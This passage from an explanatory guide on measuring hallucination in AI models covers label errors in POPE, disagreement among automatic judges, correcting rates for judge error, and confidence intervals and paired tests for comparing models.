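| Negative cases: refused | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Base rate expected in use** | 5% | 1% | depends on the mix |

The report also needs a row for replies that fit none of these classes, and the two counts behind any disclosure rate.

The base rate should come from a random sample of real inputs that people have labelled. A sample of inputs that the model flagged would make targets look more common than they are. If no labelled random sample exists, the report can give a range of base rates, such as 1% to 5%, and the precision at each end.

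A reader can calculate from the table that the model detects 95% of large objects and falsely reports 5% of absent ones. At a base rate of 5%, half of its reports of large objects would be correct. For small objects, the detection rate is 55% and the false hallucination rate is 15%, so at a base rate of 1%, only about 4% of its reports would be correct. The test's overall precision of 65% would be too high for both. If small objects appear in 5% of a reader's own pictures, the reader can use that base rate instead and get a precision of about 16%.

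## How far do labelling errors, automatic judges and small samples move the rates?

Even a complete table of counts can be wrong. The test may label an object as present when it isn't, the judge may put a reply in the wrong class, and a small set of cases may be unusually easy. In the invented test, an error of realistic size from any of these sources could move one of the rates by three to seven percentage points. Adding more cases helps only with the error from a small sample.

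### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE takes its labels from the people who annotated MSCOCO, so an object that they overlooked counts as absent. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people look at all 500 photographs again and agree on a new label for each question. These are the results as percentages of the original labels:

| Original label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
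| Absent, random version | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Absent, popular version | 93.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Absent, adversarial version | 90.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Across the three versions, 1.7% of the "absent" labels were wrong, compared with 9.3% of the "present" ones. When an object was wrongly labelled as present, the picture usually contained something similar, such as a scooter instead of a motorcycle or parsley instead of broccoli. Objects wrongly labelled as absent were mostly hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

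A wrong label directly affects only one of the two rates. If a scooter is labelled as a motorcycle and a model correctly says it isn't one, POPE records a miss. This lowers the detection rate but doesn't change the false hallucination rate, which uses only the cases labelled as absent.

Suppose 9.3% of the 200 positive cases in the invented test don't contain the target, and the model reports it in 10% of those, as it does in other negative cases. The true detection rate is then about 82% instead of 75%:

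0.907 × 82% + 0.093 × 10% ≈ 75%

If 1.7% of the 800 negative cases do contain the target, a measured false hallucination rate of 10% should be about 9%. This difference is small, but it would matter for a very good model. A model that found 95% of objects and never made a false report would still have a measured rate of 1.6%.

Wrong labels can also cause mistakes to be counted as correct. A model that answered every clear question correctly could reach a detection rate of at most 90.7% on POPE, because 9.3% of the objects it is supposed to find aren't in the images. InternVL2.5-26B scored 93.5%, so it must have answered "yes" for at least 40 or so absent objects, and POPE counted those answers as hits.

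Correcting a label moves the case to the other row of the table, so both rates can change. On the random version, the corrections raised InternVL2.5-26B's false reports from 60 to 111 and its false hallucination rate from 4.0% to 6.9%. Neuhaus and Hein found that false reports nearly doubled for most models on that version.

The corrections also changed the ranking of the 17 models by F1. The rates here are percentages averaged over the three versions:

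| Model | F1 rank, before and after | Detection rate, before and after | False hallucination rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 → 10 | 93.5 → 99.0 | 14.4 → 13.9 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 → 1 | 86.3 → 95.3 | 5.7 → 5.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 → 16 | 91.2 → 96.1 | 13.2 → 13.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 2 | 83.1 → 93.4 | 4.3 → 3.9 |

The more cautious models gained the most, because they had correctly said that many of the mislabelled objects were absent. Part of the change in F1 comes from the base rate, which fell from 50% to about 43%. But the base rate alone doesn't explain the new order, because InternVL2.5-78B also overtakes InternVL2.5-26B on Youden's J, which doesn't depend on it.

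Label errors matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. In *SpecLook* (2026), a study of a faster way for models to examine pictures, 234 answers in one set were wrong according to POPE's labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of those were right, 41 were ambiguous and 56 were clearly wrong.

Tests with machine-written negative cases have label errors too. For FINER, Xiao and colleagues had a language model propose false descriptions without seeing the picture, and some turned out to be true. For one picture, the model proposed "ground" as the absent object, but the ground was clearly visible. The researchers then had a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, choose between each true description and four supposedly false ones. If it confidently chose a "false" one, they replaced that description. In the larger of their two collections,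 which has about 24,500 objects, they replaced 3,242 descriptions.

This filter also removes some good cases. Qwen2.5-VL-72B confidently chose a false description of where a car was, so the researchers replaced the description even though it was a valid negative. They consider this loss acceptable because the filter removes bad labels. Losing such cases probably makes the test a little easier, especially for models that tend to make the same mistakes as Qwen.

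### Keyword rules, language models and human readers

A test with perfect labels still needs a judge to classify the replies. A keyword rule takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works well when the model can only answer "yes" or "no", but free text is much harder to classify because a reply such as "no sign of pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia".

Li and Liu (2026) ran a text-only test of financial summaries in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. One of their rules searched for phrases such as "remained stable" to detect unsupported claims about trends. It flagged 33 of 80 summaries (41.2%) from an ordinary model, mostly because the model had accurately repeated such phrases from the source. After checking a sample by hand, they concluded that the true rate was close to zero.

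A language model can recognise paraphrases and check a line of reasoning, but it also makes mistakes. It has to check the right part of a reply, because a reply can contain sensible prose in one field and a fabricated diagnosis in another. Human readers are usually the standard for checking the other two kinds of judge, although they are slow and sometimes disagree.

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) asked six models three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays and collected 15,408 replies. A keyword rule that could handle phrases such as "no evidence of" compared the findings in each reply with the labels. Gemini judged the replies from five of the models, and two co-authors labelled a sample of 250.

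Measured against Gemini's judgements, the keyword rule had a precision of 0.986 to 0.999 and a recall of 0.675 to 0.853. Gemini also flagged nearly everything the rule flagged, but the rule missed between 15% and 33% of what Gemini flagged. If Gemini's judgements are correct, the rule understates the hallucination rate by an amount that varies with recall. A measured rate of 60% would correspond to a true rate of about 70% at the highest recall and 88% at the lowest.

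But Gemini may well be the worse judge. These are its results on the 210 replies that both it and the human readers labelled:

| | Gemini found a hallucination | Gemini found none |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans found a hallucination** | 171 | 1 |
| **Humans found none** | 34 | 4 |

Gemini flagged 34 of the 38 replies that the human readers considered sound. Its F1 was 0.907, only slightly above the 0.901 that flagging all 210 replies would give. The keyword rule did better against the human labels, with a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.943, so many of the hallucinations the rule seemed to miss were probably false alarms from Gemini.

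The rule's near-perfect precision against Gemini isn't very informative either. Gemini flagged 97.6% of these 210 replies, so it would have agreed with about 98% of flags placed at random. A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with Gemini on 97.4% of the replies that both assessed, but this isn't very reassuring because two judges that flag almost everything will almost always agree.

The human labels are open to question because the two readers had training in clinical informatics, and a radiologist might have judged some of the replies differently.

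### Three judges of the same outputs

*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rate can depend on the choice of judge. Models answered 371 questions about satellite and aerial pictures and explained their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max then each checked the same outputs for factual and logical errors. Logical errors here include invalid reasoning and self-contradiction by the model, so their rate is a different measure from the logical-violation detection rate, which concerns contradictions in the input.

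These are the percentages of outputs with a logical error according to each judge, with the combined rate that the paper reports. (The column headings in the paper's table of individual judges are out of order, so these figures come from the column whose values fit the logical category.)

| Model | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-max | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 21.0 |
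| Claude 3.7 | 9.4 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.9 | 28.3 | 16.2 | 34.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.0 | 23.5 | 16.7 | 27.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro found twice as many logical errors in LLaVA's outputs as in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but GPT-5.2 found fewer in LLaVA's. The combined rate is higher than any single judge's because, once at least two judges agreed that an output contained a hallucination, the researchers counted it as logical if any one judge had labelled it that way.

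Whether the paper's own method, RADAR, appeared to reduce errors also depended on the judge. RADAR makes a model zoom in on the relevant part of a picture before it answers. When the researchers added it to a model called GeoZero, the share of outputs with a factual error fell from 48.0% to 39.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and from 45.0% to 33.4% with Qwen3-max, but rose from 60.9% to 63.6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

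On a sample of 100 outputs, GPT-5.2 agreed with human readers 95% of the time, Qwen3-max 75% and Gemini 3 Pro 67%. This supports the claim that RADAR helps. But the readers judged only whether an output contained a hallucination, so the check can't show which judge was right about logical errors.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A tester who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true rate with simple algebra. Suppose the judge labels each reply to a negative case as a false report or not. Its sensitivity is the share of actual false reports that it labels as false reports, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it does not label that way.

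The judge's flags come from both groups:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction in the same way. The correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978.

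In the invented test, the judge flagged 80 of 800 negative cases as false reports, or 10%. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95, the true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%, which is about 53 false reports. The judge correctly flagged about 43 of them and wrongly flagged about 37 other replies, so nearly half of its flags were wrong.

The same judge can make a rate look too high or too low:

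| True rate | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 6.7% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 72.5% |

The judge overstates the rate of false reports when they are rare, because it has many sound replies to flag by mistake, and understates it when they are common, because it misses more of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two kinds of mistake cancel at one particular rate, which is 20% for this judge. The judge also makes differences between models look smaller. A model with a true rate of 2% makes a tenth as many false reports as one with a true rate of 20%, but with this judge it appears to make about a third as many.

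The detection rate needs a separate correction, because the judge's error rates may differ on replies to positive cases. If refusals are a third class, the formula needs more terms, because the judge can confuse any two of the classes.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the judge's Youden's J. If J is zero, the judge's flags contain no information about the true rate, so no correction is possible. If J is slightly above zero, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the corrected rate.

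Gemini in the chest X-ray study comes close to this. On the 210 replies, its sensitivity was 171 of 172 and its specificity was 4 of 38, so J is about 0.10. If it flagged 95% of the replies in a new set, the formula would give a corrected rate of about 56%. But the specificity estimate is based on only 38 replies, and the true value could easily be anywhere from 4% to 24%. At 24%, the corrected rate would be about 81%, and at 4% it would be below zero, which is impossible.

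A better judge can also produce a negative corrected rate. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of replies even when none are false reports. If it flags only 3%, the formula gives −2.7%. The usual fix is to report zero with an interval, but the specificity measured earlier may not apply to the new replies.

The final interval therefore has to include uncertainty about the judge. Suppose a tester estimated the sensitivity of 0.80 from 100 actual false reports and the specificity of 0.95 from 100 other replies. Treating both as exact would give a 95% interval of about 4% to 9% around the corrected rate of 6.7%. The method of Lee and colleagues, which includes this uncertainty, gives an interval of 0% to about 12%. Nearly all of the extra width comes from the specificity, so checking more of the other replies by hand would narrow the interval more than checking more false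 reports.

The correction can also make a comparison worse if the judge is less accurate for one model than for another. Suppose model A has a true false hallucination rate of 10% and model B has 6%. The judge's specificity is 0.95 for A but only 0.90 for B, perhaps because B writes longer replies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Rate according to the judge | 12.5% | 14.2% |
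| After correcting both with A's figures | 10.0% | 12.3% |

The judge ranks the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction widens the gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal in real data from text-only exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. One of the study's comparisons with a shared correction confidently ranked these two models in the wrong order.

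The solution is to have people label a sample of replies from every model in the comparison. This removes much of the saving from using an automatic judge, but without these labels the tester can't know whether one correction fits all the models.

### How many cases a rate needs

Even with perfect labels and a perfect judge, a rate measured on a limited number of cases is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. If many testers drew fresh samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

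The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates like these because it still works when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate *p* from *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The *n* must be the denominator of the rate in question, not the size of the whole test:

| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
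|---|---|---|
| 150 hits in 200 positive cases | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| 15 hits in 20 positive cases | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 80 false reports in 800 negative cases | 10% | 8% to 12% |
| 0 false reports in 50 negative cases | 0% | 0% to 7% |

A test with 20 positive cases and 100,000 negative ones would still have an interval of 53% to 89% for its detection rate, because that rate is calculated only from the positive cases. The large total makes the rate look much more precise than it is.

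In the last row, the model made no false reports in 50 cases, but the Wilson interval still allows for a true rate of up to about 7%. A simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give an interval of 0% to 0%, which would wrongly rule out any higher rate. By the Wilson method, GPT-5's 0% false report rate on the 100 photographs in LADBench is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 380 negative cases with no false reports.

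These formulas assume that the cases are independent, which often isn't true. FPCO-Dialog's 7,560 wrong descriptions come from 1,080 pictures, with each picture's error repeated seven times. If a model always gave the same result on all seven repeats, the test would effectively have 1,080 cases, and an interval based on 7,560 would be less than half as wide as it should be. One solution is to resample whole pictures instead of single questions when estimating the uncertainty.

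### Comparing two models on the same cases

Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better. If both were tested on the same cases, the tester can compare their results case by case. Only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better.

Suppose model A finds the target in 150 of 200 positive cases and model B in 140 of the same 200. Separate intervals give 69% to 80% for A and 63% to 76% for B. The same totals can arise in very different ways:

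| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models found the target | 138 | 110 |
| Only A found it | 12 | 40 |
| Only B found it | 2 | 30 |
| Neither found it | 48 | 20 |

McNemar's test assumes that the models are equally good, so each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so A is probably better. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would happen about 28% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a difference.

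Li and Liu used this test to compare two retrained versions of their model on the same 240 inputs. Their rule for invented sums of money flagged 82.5% of the summaries from one version and 90.8% from the other, and the two Wilson intervals overlap slightly. However, for 46 inputs the rule flagged only one version's summary. The counts imply that 33 of those flagged summaries came from the version with the higher rate and 13 from the other. If both versions were equally likely to be flagged, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

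A paired test can also show that an apparent difference could easily be due to chance. In the peer review study, the trained Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on only three of the 20 faulty reviews, all in Qwen's favour. If the models were equally likely to detect a fault, three disagreements would all favour the same model 25% of the time, so these 20 reviews can't establish that Qwen has the higher detection rate. The evidence that Claude raises fewer false alarms is much stronger. Qwen had 252 and Claude only 3, so at least 249 disagreements favour Claude and at most 3 favour Qwen.
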